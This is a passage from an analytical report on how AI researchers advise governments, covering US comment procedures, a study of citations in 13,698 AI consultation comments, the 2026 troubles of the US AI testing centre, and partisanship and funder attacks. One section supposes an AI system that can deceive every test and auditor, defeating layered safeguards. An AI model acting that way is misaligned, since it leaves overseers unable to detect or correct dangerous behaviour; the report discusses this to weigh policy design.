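US agencies consult on AI in two main ways. In a request for information, an agency asks questions before it has decided what to do. In February 2024, for example, while preparing a report for the White House, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked about AI models whose weights anyone can download. With a proposed rule, an agency publishes the text it intends to adopt for comment, as Commerce did that September with a requirement to report large training runs.

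Federal agencies have a legal duty to answer comments on proposed rules, but not on requests for information. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal rulemaking, requires only notice of the subject, some opportunity for public input and "a bare-bones explanation" of the final choice, according to a passage quoted in *Good Cause for Goodness’ Sake*. Judges added the duty to respond to comments. For decades, as Levin (2025) explains, courts considered an agency's response to comments when deciding whether its rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court went further and described considering and responding to comments as a procedural duty under the Act.

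Suppose several engineers object that nobody can measure a threshold in a proposed AI rule. The agency can keep the threshold, but it has to explain why. If it ignores the objection, a company could ask a court to strike the rule down.

A researcher is therefore guaranteed a reply only late in the process, when officials have already spent months on the text. A request for information comes earlier, when officials may still be undecided, but they can ignore the submissions. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research showing that organisations with money, by contrast, have extensive influence both before and during the formal comment period.

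Agencies typically sort comments by issue, so that staff can answer an objection once however many people raise it. They publish the answers in a "response to comments" document. Gehrke and Paz (2024), in *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, describe the process at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and say that other agencies work similarly. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* covers 417 comments from groups and 720 mass campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to write in. The EPA acknowledged about 80% of each, but it referred to a group's comment 14 times on average and to a campaign three times.

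Agencies can also skip the comment period if they have "good cause". Minovi and Choiniere (2025), in *Access Denied*, found that six science agencies skipped public comment on 182 of roughly 600 final rules, or about 30%, in the first six months of President Trump's second term. They wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes much of the administration's deregulation. Some of the omissions may also have been lawful. Even so, researchers can't count on a chance to comment before a rule takes effect.

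### 13,698 comments on AI

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence about AI that people send to US agencies. They found 40 consultations by ten agencies that were strongly related to AI and led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The consultations drew 13,698 comments.

Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. Individuals had written about 80% of these, and most of the others were form letters. After also removing duplicates and files without readable text, they had 2,664 comments left, 19% of the original number. Their results therefore describe only the long comments that agencies receive.

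They then used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To test this, they marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. About 80% of the citations the model extracted matched ones they had marked, and it found between 81% and 90% of the marked citations, depending on the type. They sorted the citations by kind of source using simple rules and a second model, Claude Opus 5. They checked 623 of Opus's confident classifications, and 620 were right. Their method for classifying organisations was less accurate, with 84% correct in a test of 100.

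Tran and colleagues classified 26,540 citations, of which 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources. The table shows how commenters differed, adjusted for comment length. The first column is each group's ratio multiplied by the model's estimate for a business comment of typical length, about four citations.

| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
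|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 (not significant) | 3.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 (not significant) |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 (not significant) |

Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses. Trade associations cited over three times as much law as businesses, a group that includes the kinds of firms they represent. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms rely on informal sources and leave the legal argument to their associations. Their abstract also says that universities and government bodies cited significantly more legal sources than businesses, but their estimates don't support this. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.58 to 2.44 for universities and 0.94 to 8.55 for government bodies, and both include 1,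 which would mean no difference.

Of the research citations whose status Tran and colleagues could determine, 41.9% were to preprints (papers posted before peer review) and the rest were to peer-reviewed articles. The preprint share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society organisations, but commenter type made no significant difference after they accounted for comment length and the habits of individual organisations. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 had later passed peer review, and more may follow because many were recent. A researcher with a relevant paper needn't wait for peer review before sending it to an agency.

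More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work, but just 38 made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (55%). These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite themselves most, because an earlier study of food companies had found this, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter.

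Their discussion nevertheless describes businesses as the commenters who most often refer to their own research. But 40% of the research articles that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. Preprints, which are less tested, made up 64% of businesses' self-citations to research, compared with 39% for universities, though the business figure comes from only 117 citations.

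### Can companies flood the record?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical information to regulators. AI companies seem well placed to do this because they know the most about their models. Tran and colleagues reasoned that if AI companies were doing this through comments, their comments should contain more technical evidence than other commenters'. The companies' comments instead contain fewer citations of every kind than those of any other group except individuals, though a few of the differences are too small to be significant. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the view that comments alone let industry control what regulators see. They stress "alone" because companies also lobby, testify to Congress and influence media coverage.

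The comparison misses some ways capture could happen. It holds length constant, but Wagner's concern is volume. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 of the 2,664 comments, and a very long submission can take up an official's week even if it has few citations per page. Holm and Goodwin describe organised interests that submit massive comments, apparently to pack the record for later lawsuits. A company can also report its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and the agency may have no other source for them. The findings are evidence against one version of the worry, that companies overwhelm regulators with published research, but they are weaker evidence about information that only companies hold.

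Tran and colleagues also see civil society groups as honest brokers, because these groups cite a wide range of sources, and businesses as issue advocates. This is doubtful, because a campaign group can cite 40 varied sources in favour of a single ban, and the researchers didn't record which policies the comments supported.

### How often a comment changes a rule

Tran and colleagues couldn't measure influence because many of the 40 consultations haven't led to regulation. The best evidence comes from rulemaking on other subjects. In Love's study of federal rules, only about a third of the citations to comments came with a change to the text, and the agency might have made some of those changes anyway. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Citations are therefore a poor measure of influence, and a research group that reports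 them to its donors should also report what changed.

*When Will They Listen?*, an older Mercatus Center study, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies answered arguments about a rule's legal basis at length but rarely changed the policy in response. An AI researcher is therefore more likely to succeed by asking an agency to say whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two than by asking it to abandon compute thresholds.

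Sending many copies of the same request seldom helps. Balla, Beck and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood*, studied more than 1,000 mass campaigns and found that agencies usually responded, but the final rules were seldom consistent with what the campaigns wanted. *A review of public comments* describes an apparent exception from 2022. The agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, had proposed terms for covering an Alzheimer's treatment that excluded people with Down syndrome. More than 1,000 comments, over a tenth of the total, came from their relatives and carers, and the agency removed the exclusion. These commenters asked for one specific change and had direct experience of its effects.

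The quality of a comment may also matter more than the status of the person who sends it. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to other members, but it responded more to better comments. This is encouraging for researchers without political power, although even a junior member of Congress is harder to ignore than a junior researcher.

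### Three governments ask about AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The American one was the NTIA's request for comment on open weights.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Models with open weights |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
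| Responses | 510, of which 447 published | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of those published | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 74% |
| Share from universities and think tanks | 15% of those published | Mostly within the 58% above | 8% |
| What followed | Interim response in January 2024 and a temporary expert group | Final roadmap six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure intact | Report in July 2024 that didn't show how comments had affected it |

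In each country, far fewer than one person in 10,000 responded. Aaronson and Moreno blame weak publicity and difficult material. The NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened and didn't attach it to the announcement. One respondent complained of trouble finding it.

George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), a press summary, says that most submissions came from academics, firms and policy insiders. This fits Colombia, but in the United States nearly three-quarters came from individuals. Some of these individuals may have been insiders writing under their own names, and 81 were anonymous, so the figures can't show how many were ordinary members of the public.

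Australia put the most effort into its consultation. Officials invited written submissions and held 12 meetings with a total attendance of 549. The government's response described what people had said and answered some submissions individually, including ones from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous member of the public. Submissions calling for specialised oversight helped inspire the temporary expert group, which worked until September 2024.

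Aaronson and Moreno still concluded that none of the three governments had really been responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, where the expert group was a small but real result. They could also judge only what governments made visible. Colombia's science ministry told them its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the team couldn't have made many large changes in six days. The NTIA had no legal duty to explain how it had used the answers it received, and officials may have learned from them without saying so. Governments could make influence much easier to trace by publishing successive drafts, as the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice did.

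The low numbers matter less to a researcher with specialised evidence than to someone who wants a representative sample of public opinion. Only 25 of the NTIA's 326 submissions came from universities, think tanks and other research groups. Officials could have read all 25 in a few days, so a good submission had a reasonable chance of reaching somebody working on the report.

### Why answer another one?

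Many researchers doubt that responding to consultations is worth the effort. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey (2024) reflect on their own contributions to AI policy in Britain and Canada, and on the prospect of "still more consultation". They accept that consultations let experts contribute to public debate and policy, but found that certain messages came to dominate the process, including hype and the idea that AI's spread is inevitable. A researcher who takes part may lend weight to those messages while trying to criticise them.

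For example, a government might ask how to speed up the use of AI in hospitals. A doctor who thinks hospitals should wait for better trials has no obvious place to say so, and a careful answer to the question will look like support for the plan. The doctor can start by rejecting the premise, but officials who sort comments by question may file the objection under "other". Powell and McKelvey reflect on personal experience, so their account doesn't show how common such problems are.

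Researchers have the strongest reason to take part when the consultation is on a proposed rule. Meyer, Boxer and colleagues (2026), in *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health*, point out that a comment becomes part of the official record, where it can serve as evidence if anyone challenges the rule in court. Courts are also generally reluctant to consider an objection that nobody raised during the comment period, so a researcher's comment can keep an argument available for others. Companies can also use the record, including to attack a rule that the researcher supports.

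Meyer and colleagues also describe comments that seem to have had an effect. In 2023 the EPA consulted on a method for assessing the combined risk of several phthalates, chemicals often used in plastics. Scientists from the Science Action Network, a group of over 250 researchers and health professionals, objected to parts of it, and the EPA took up some of their points in its draft analysis of December 2024. Some of Meyer's co-authors work for the university programme that hosts the network, so this isn't an independent evaluation. A similar network for AI could alert researchers to consultations and help them avoid writing duplicate comments.

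Consultations are also useful to people without contacts. The Center for Progressive Reform notes that the US Administrative Procedure Act entitles "interested persons" to send "written data, views, or arguments". A doctoral student can send a finding to an agency without knowing anyone there, and journalists, legislators' staff and other researchers can read it too. In Britain, AI companies and their allies had hundreds of documented meetings with ministers in a year, while most researchers had none. A comment takes a few days to write and doesn't require an invitation, though it is no substitute for those meetings.

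### What to put in a submission

Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators about what influences federal rules. The regulators valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, according to Tran and colleagues. Meyer and colleagues take four pieces of advice from the survey:

- Put substance before volume.
- Offer the kind of evidence that regulators value.
- Help them get information that is hard to find.
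- Write about your own area of research.

NIST's current consultation on measuring uplift from AI systems is a good opportunity to apply this advice. Suppose a draft recommended comparing 30 people who use an AI system with 30 who don't. A useful comment would quote that sentence and explain that if the system raised people's success rate from 20% to 30%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the testers would need about 290 people in each group. A comment that said the sample was too small and attached six papers would be weaker.

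The comment would then suggest replacement wording, such as a requirement to calculate the sample size before starting. It would link to the calculation so officials could check it, and mention any trials the author had run. Since many organisations can't recruit 580 people, it should also cover what a smaller test could still show. If the author works for a company that sells such tests, the comment should disclose that.

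The survey shows what former regulators say they valued, which may differ from what changed their decisions. Environmental agencies also have much longer experience of using science in rules than AI agencies do. But a specific comment also lets its author check the result. When NIST publishes its final practices, the author can see whether the sentence about sample size has changed.

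## What are the risks of working closely with government?

A researcher who answers a consultation needs only a fair reading, but one who works more closely with government depends on officials for a job, a meeting or permission to publish, any of which they can withdraw. Closer work can also change what the researcher is willing to say and whose side others think the researcher is on.

### The US testing centre in 2026

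Researchers give up the most independence when they join the government. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute, the main US body for testing AI, in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But no law set its tasks, and neither AI companies nor other agencies had to act on its findings.

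In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns lost the post within a week, and accounts of how it happened differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Commerce picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, and observers attributed this partly to the White House's hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply chain risk. If Transformer's account is right, Burns lost the post because of a former employer's dispute with the government, not because of any finding or opinion.

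Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. In early June, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. They were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

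That month the administration also imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question a few days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. The outcome depended more on a contest between people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

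Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. By October the body had its present name, CAISSI, and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce, according to Reuters. In November an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two unnamed former officials as saying that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. CAISSI still had no permanent head and had not resumed publishing its research.

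Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. So far there is good evidence only that it has muted them. The security argument for muting has some merit, because a report on how well a model finds flaws in power station software could help an attacker choose a model. But a general stop on publishing findings covers much more than such reports. In a letter from his office (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd pointed out that CAISI's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", which would let CAISI withhold secrets. CAISI can still publish some guidance, such as the draft practices for measuring uplift that are now open for comment, but not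 the results of its own tests.

Some people welcome the move towards the White House because it might bring the centre more prominence and money. The decision on Mythos and Fable gives them a good argument. CAISI, which sat inside an institute within a department, was free to run its tests, but the people making the decision mostly ignored it. Staff who report to the White House might at least take part next time. More money would also help. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AISI, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the centre's funding at $15 million by including half of a two-year loan, and AISI's at almost six times that.

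AISI is also a reason to doubt that distance from politicians is what protects a testing body. It is part of the government, and one of its leaders advised the Prime Minister for much of this year. Yet Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on recent models list several weaknesses that AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI, which may explain much of the difference. Ministers' willingness to let the results be released probably matters too.

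Transformer suggests writing CAISI's role into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would do this and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But if the law only lists the centre's tasks, a White House could let it do them all and still forbid it to publish.

### Advice that officials already accept

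Self-censorship needs no order, so it is harder to detect than a ban on publishing, which eventually reaches the newspapers. A researcher notices which suggestions officials like, begins the next meeting with similar ones, and after a few years has stopped mentioning the others.

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI has criticized the French group CeSIA, which counts how often official documents cite its recommendations. According to Charbel-Raphael, Alfour argues that officials cite language that was already inside the Overton window, the range of policies politicians consider acceptable to discuss. A rising count may therefore mean that officials have shaped CeSIA's advice rather than the other way around.

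This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a group measures its success by citations and makes 40 recommendations a year. Thirty are already acceptable to officials, and each has a 20% chance of being cited. Ten are radical, and each has a 1% chance. The group can expect 6.1 citations, with only 0.1 coming from the radical recommendations. If it replaces those ten with acceptable ones, it can expect 8 citations, an increase of almost a third, but it no longer recommends anything that officials would find difficult.

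Insiders answer that small measures add up. Evaluations, incident reports, audits and liability rules each miss some dangers, but a danger has to get past all of them to cause harm. Safety engineers compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes don't line up. If five measures each miss 30% of dangerous systems, and their failures are independent, only 0.24% of those systems get past all five (0.3⁵). A sixth such measure would cut that to 0.07%.

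Charbel-Raphael accepts that this reasoning fails if the measures tend to miss the same systems. Suppose one dangerous system in ten can deceive every test and auditor. The five measures would then miss about 10.2% of dangerous systems, and adding the sixth would lower that only to 10.1%. A group that spent two years getting the sixth measure adopted would have achieved almost nothing, even if many documents cited it.

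Charbel-Raphael argues that policies are less likely than technical safeguards to fail together, because an audit might fail for political reasons, a threshold for technical reasons and a liability rule for legal reasons. This is plausible when a clever AI system defeats them, but less plausible when the government changes. President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the duties to report training runs and safety tests at the same time.

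A better defence of small measures is that some of them produce evidence. Charbel-Raphael hopes that tighter control of AI systems will catch one misbehaving, which would make politicians willing to do more. California's new requirement to report serious incidents could also make a stronger law acceptable if a bad enough incident is reported.

Insiders can also be wrong about what officials will accept. People who knew the British Parliament warned ControlAI that no politician would sign a statement mentioning extinction, but about a third of the politicians it briefed signed. ControlAI would not have learned this if it had followed the warning. Signing a statement is much easier for a backbencher than passing a new law is for a minister, so the signatures don't prove that the government would have listened to equally blunt advice.

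Charbel-Raphael recommends delivering a blunt message by inviting officials to an event where other people speak freely, rather than putting it in a memo. AI Safety Connect has held such events alongside the international AI summits. Officials there heard the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy explain why he considers catastrophe almost certain, and some were shaken, according to Charbel-Raphael. This way, the host can keep a good relationship with the officials, although they may still wonder how much of the speech the host believes.

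### Contacts who leave

Private advice also depends on its recipient staying in the job. Charbel-Raphael calls this a dangerous "single point of failure" for groups that focus on the executive branch, since one election can remove all their contacts there.

The 2025 change of president had this effect on people who worked with the US institute. A month after the inauguration, Fortune (2025) reported that neither the institute nor its parent, NIST, had a permanent head. NIST's director had left to run a private standards organisation, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced that she was leaving.

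In 2026, power over AI policy moved between a handful of people within months, without an election. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described how the dispute over Anthropic's models had made Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick central again after insiders had considered him out of favour. David Sacks had stopped being the White House's AI czar by the summer, and in October the President gave that role to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. A researcher who began helping Fall in April, hoping to become a trusted adviser, might have succeeded just as Fall resigned.

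Some results of private advice outlast the contact that produced them. The questions on whistleblowers that CeSIA helped add to the G7's questionnaire remain when an adviser changes jobs. Technical staff may also stay after their director leaves. CAISI kept testing models under both presidents, and a researcher with a better test could still have found someone there who understood it.

Lost access can also return. The administration that removed "safety" from the institute's name agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. A researcher who had kept in touch with the technical staff would have been well placed to help. But a group can't plan on such a change. Charbel-Raphael says much of CeSIA's international work will have to wait if the United States refuses to take part until 2028, so even a French group with good contacts in Paris depends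 partly on an American election. Legislatures and public opinion move more slowly, but Charbel-Raphael thinks support there is more likely to survive a hostile government.

### How AI became partisan in the states

A researcher who works closely with one government may look like a supporter of the party that runs it. This matters more as the subject becomes partisan. Jacobson and colleagues studied how that happens in US state legislatures, using a survey from late 2021 and early 2022 and four case studies from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

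A survey sent to 7,355 legislators received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what government should do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's own expertise in AI, which is what an AI institute provides. Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans replied, so a gap of less than roughly 18 points could easily be due to chance. These disagreements are large enough to take seriously, but there may also be smaller differences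 on some questions where the two groups appeared to agree.

The case studies covered five bills that became law.

| Bill | What it did | Main argument | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the tools that judge whether defendants are safe to release before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants when AI assesses their video interviews, and get consent | Notice and consent | Both parties |
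| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Racial bias and the burden on business | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their systems for discrimination and report the results | Racial discrimination | Democrats for, Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Several social risks | Both parties, with Republicans divided |

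Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make an AI bill partisan: how its supporters describe the problem, how strict the remedy is, who speaks for and against it, and which older political argument it becomes part of. A bill about "black box" software could attract support from both parties, while one about racial bias revived an existing dispute between them.

Academic witnesses may help a bill win votes. Six academics testified for Colorado's facial recognition bill, which won some Republican votes, while none appeared in the hearings on the insurance bill, which won no Republican votes. But weaker opposition might explain the whole difference, since only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill and the insurance bill faced ten industry associations and two chambers of commerce.

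In the survey, Republicans valued academics slightly less than Democrats did as advisers on AI in general, but the difference disappeared on specific questions. Both parties ranked academics second of seven groups to listen to on ethical issues, and third on security and competition. A researcher can probably reach more Republicans by offering to explain one test of an AI model than by offering views on AI policy.

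Jacobson and colleagues think agreement became harder after 2022, as company lobbyists organised and legislators turned to stricter rules. But some opposition to AI companies still crosses party lines. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, said that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were among those who supported a declaration on AI that his group also backed. Cumming has an interest in making the coalition sound broad, and the newspaper noted that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Budd's letter is better evidence, because in it a Republican senator asked a Republican White House to let government researchers publish.

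### Attacks on funders

A research group can also seem partisan because of its donors. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. Digital Journal reported that Sacks also called the company "left-wing" and said it was lobbying for "the old Biden AI agenda". Critics could now accuse any research group they can link to Anthropic of both partisanship and seeking regulatory capture.

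The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) linked White House AI policy to an investor in Anthropic. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), joined Biden's White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's money, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, who was Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan then helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them.

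These facts don't show that Moskovitz or Anthropic influenced the policy, and the article concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the President and senior White House staff. The government had also reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, but this didn't prevent the attack, which was more about CSET's income than his own pay.

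In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Senator Ted Cruz had made the wider accusation that AI fellows were shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The criticism continued in September 2026, when *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) questioned the independence of groups that warn about AI.

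Some of these attacks use figures that are easy to misread. A Bull Moose Project report, which the New York Post covered, put this donor network's gifts to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at over $611 million and said that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. That percentage describes only the candidates, so it doesn't show how much of the $611 million was partisan. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, calls the newspaper's account deceptive. Even so, a Republican staffer who has read the newspaper's account may be less willing to meet a researcher whose salary comes from the same donors.

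### When a warning encourages a race

Officials may also believe a researcher's warning but draw the opposite conclusion. Someone who says that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity is claiming both that it will be very powerful and that it will be dangerous. An official who worries about China may react mainly to the claim that it will be powerful.

This can happen even if the official accepts both claims. Suppose the official values a lead over China at 10 units if AI is merely useful and at 100 if it would decide a war. A briefing raises the official's estimate of the chance that AI would be decisive from 5% to 50%, so the expected value of the lead rises from 14.5 to 55. The same briefing raises the official's estimate of the chance that racing causes a catastrophe from 1% to 10%.

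| How bad the official thinks a catastrophe would be | Net value of racing before the briefing | Net value of racing after it |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of 200 | 12.5 | 35 |
| A loss of 1,000 | 4.5 | −45 |

The briefing makes racing more attractive to the first official and turns the second against it. Its effect also depends on what each official expects China to do. If China would cause the same catastrophe anyway, holding back wouldn't prevent it, and even the second official has a reason to race.

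The best-known historical parallel is the atomic bomb. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might develop one and asked the government to speed up American research. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, an early step towards the Manhattan Project. In July 1945, Szilard petitioned against using the bomb on Japan unless the country had first refused public terms of surrender. His experience is a better example of advisers losing control over how a government uses their work than of a government misunderstanding their advice, because Roosevelt acted on what the letter requested.

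Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, although Yudkowsky is among the earliest and most pessimistic writers on its dangers. Altman credited him with interesting many people in the subject, including some who went on to build AI. This is the opinion of an opponent in the debate over those dangers, and it concerns founders and investors more than officials.

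The US response to Mythos in 2026 is the closest recent case involving a government. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to an early version because of the model's hacking abilities. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency was using it, even though Hegseth had declared Anthropic a security risk. An intelligence agency that hears a model can break into computers also learns that the model would be useful to it. In June the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's next model, Fable. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the decision chaotic. The government was treating a dangerous model as something to keep for Americans, although the ban may also have made misuse abroad less likely.

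The same fears also pushed the White House towards more caution. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May testing agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier policy of innovating quickly, without guardrails, to beat China. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, makes the opposite complaint, that "doomerism" will make America fall behind in the race. On this evidence, warnings have led to both more testing and more nationalism, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Staying silent might not help much, because AI companies advertise their models' power anyway.

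Researchers have some control over what officials take from a warning. Budd's letter argues for publishing safety research by appealing to American leadership over China, which may be a good way to persuade this White House but also repeats the idea that AI is a race to win. Schiff and Schiff's emails to state legislators did equally well when they emphasised ethics instead of competition, so researchers may not need to present AI as a race, at least to get a first hearing.

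It also helps to say what the official should do. Charbel-Raphael suggests that civil society's advantage may lie in proposing actions, since incidents such as Mythos show the danger better than any open letter. He doesn't fully accept this, because officials learned about cyberattacks from Mythos but not about biological weapons or loss of control. A proposal to compare test results with China, or to check each other's data centres, would at least give a worried official an alternative to racing.

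### Comparing the protections

No single protection covers all these dangers, and some make another one worse.

| Protection | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A right to publish | When a host wants to bury a finding | Officials can claim that almost anything is a security matter |
| Several funders | When a donor changes its mind or attracts criticism | Critics may treat similar donors as one network |
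| Contact with more than one party | After an election, or when a subject becomes partisan | It rewards dropping whatever divides the parties |
| A stated point at which to leave | When limits tighten gradually | The government loses the researcher's knowledge |

A right to publish needs to be in place before a dispute arises. CAISI published its reports out of habit, so a few officials could stop publication with an instruction. Congress could require a public summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days, with any secret details in a separate document for a congressional committee. Officials would then have to tell the committee why they had withheld something. Outside researchers can get a weaker right to publish through a contract, as the Foreign Office's fellows do. Neither protection stops researchers from deciding not to write a paper that officials might dislike.

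Having several funders protects a group's budget better than its reputation. A group that gets 95% of its money from one foundation may close if the foundation loses interest, while one that gets 30% can probably carry on. But the Bull Moose Project's report treats many donors as one "tight network", and its readers would see little difference between five foundations with the same worries about AI. Money from a source with different politics, or from a public research council, would help the group's reputation more, but it may be harder to get.

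Contact with both parties would have helped most with the changes of 2025, when people who knew only Biden's officials had to start again. But dealing with both parties takes more time and can encourage self-censorship. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the tools were free of bias. It won unanimous support after its sponsor removed that requirement but kept the public's right to inspect the tools. This may well have been a good bargain, because inspection can reveal bias. A researcher who concluded from this example that they should never mention bias to a Republican would be giving up more than the sponsor did.

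Before starting, researchers can write down what would make them leave and give a copy to a colleague or their home employer. This is meant to stop them from accepting a series of restrictions, each only slightly worse than the last. Leaving is easier for someone on loan from a university, who usually has a job to return to, than for a permanent official. A tester who had promised to resign if CAISI withheld reports "without a security reason" would still be there, because officials did give a security reason. A condition such as "if no report has appeared for six months and no congressional committee has seen one" would be easier to apply.

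Resigning may not change anything. Fall left in July, and the centre was still not publishing in November. A resignation puts more pressure on a government if the researcher can explain the reason publicly, or if several colleagues have set the same limit. The public also loses when an expert resigns, because a small testing body can't easily replace them and the successor may object less. That loss is a reason to set the limit at something serious, such as a concealed danger, and to put up with ordinary frustrations like an edited paragraph or a cancelled meeting.

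## How should a researcher decide when, with whom and how firmly to advise?

A right to publish protects researchers once they have agreed to work with officials, but before agreeing they have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a recommendation. In 2021 the Biden administration told US agencies to make "evidence-based decisions", but as Tran and colleagues note, such commitments do not specify which kinds of evidence count as credible.

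### Who gains from waiting for proof?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may adopt a useless or harmful rule, while those who wait may leave people exposed to danger.

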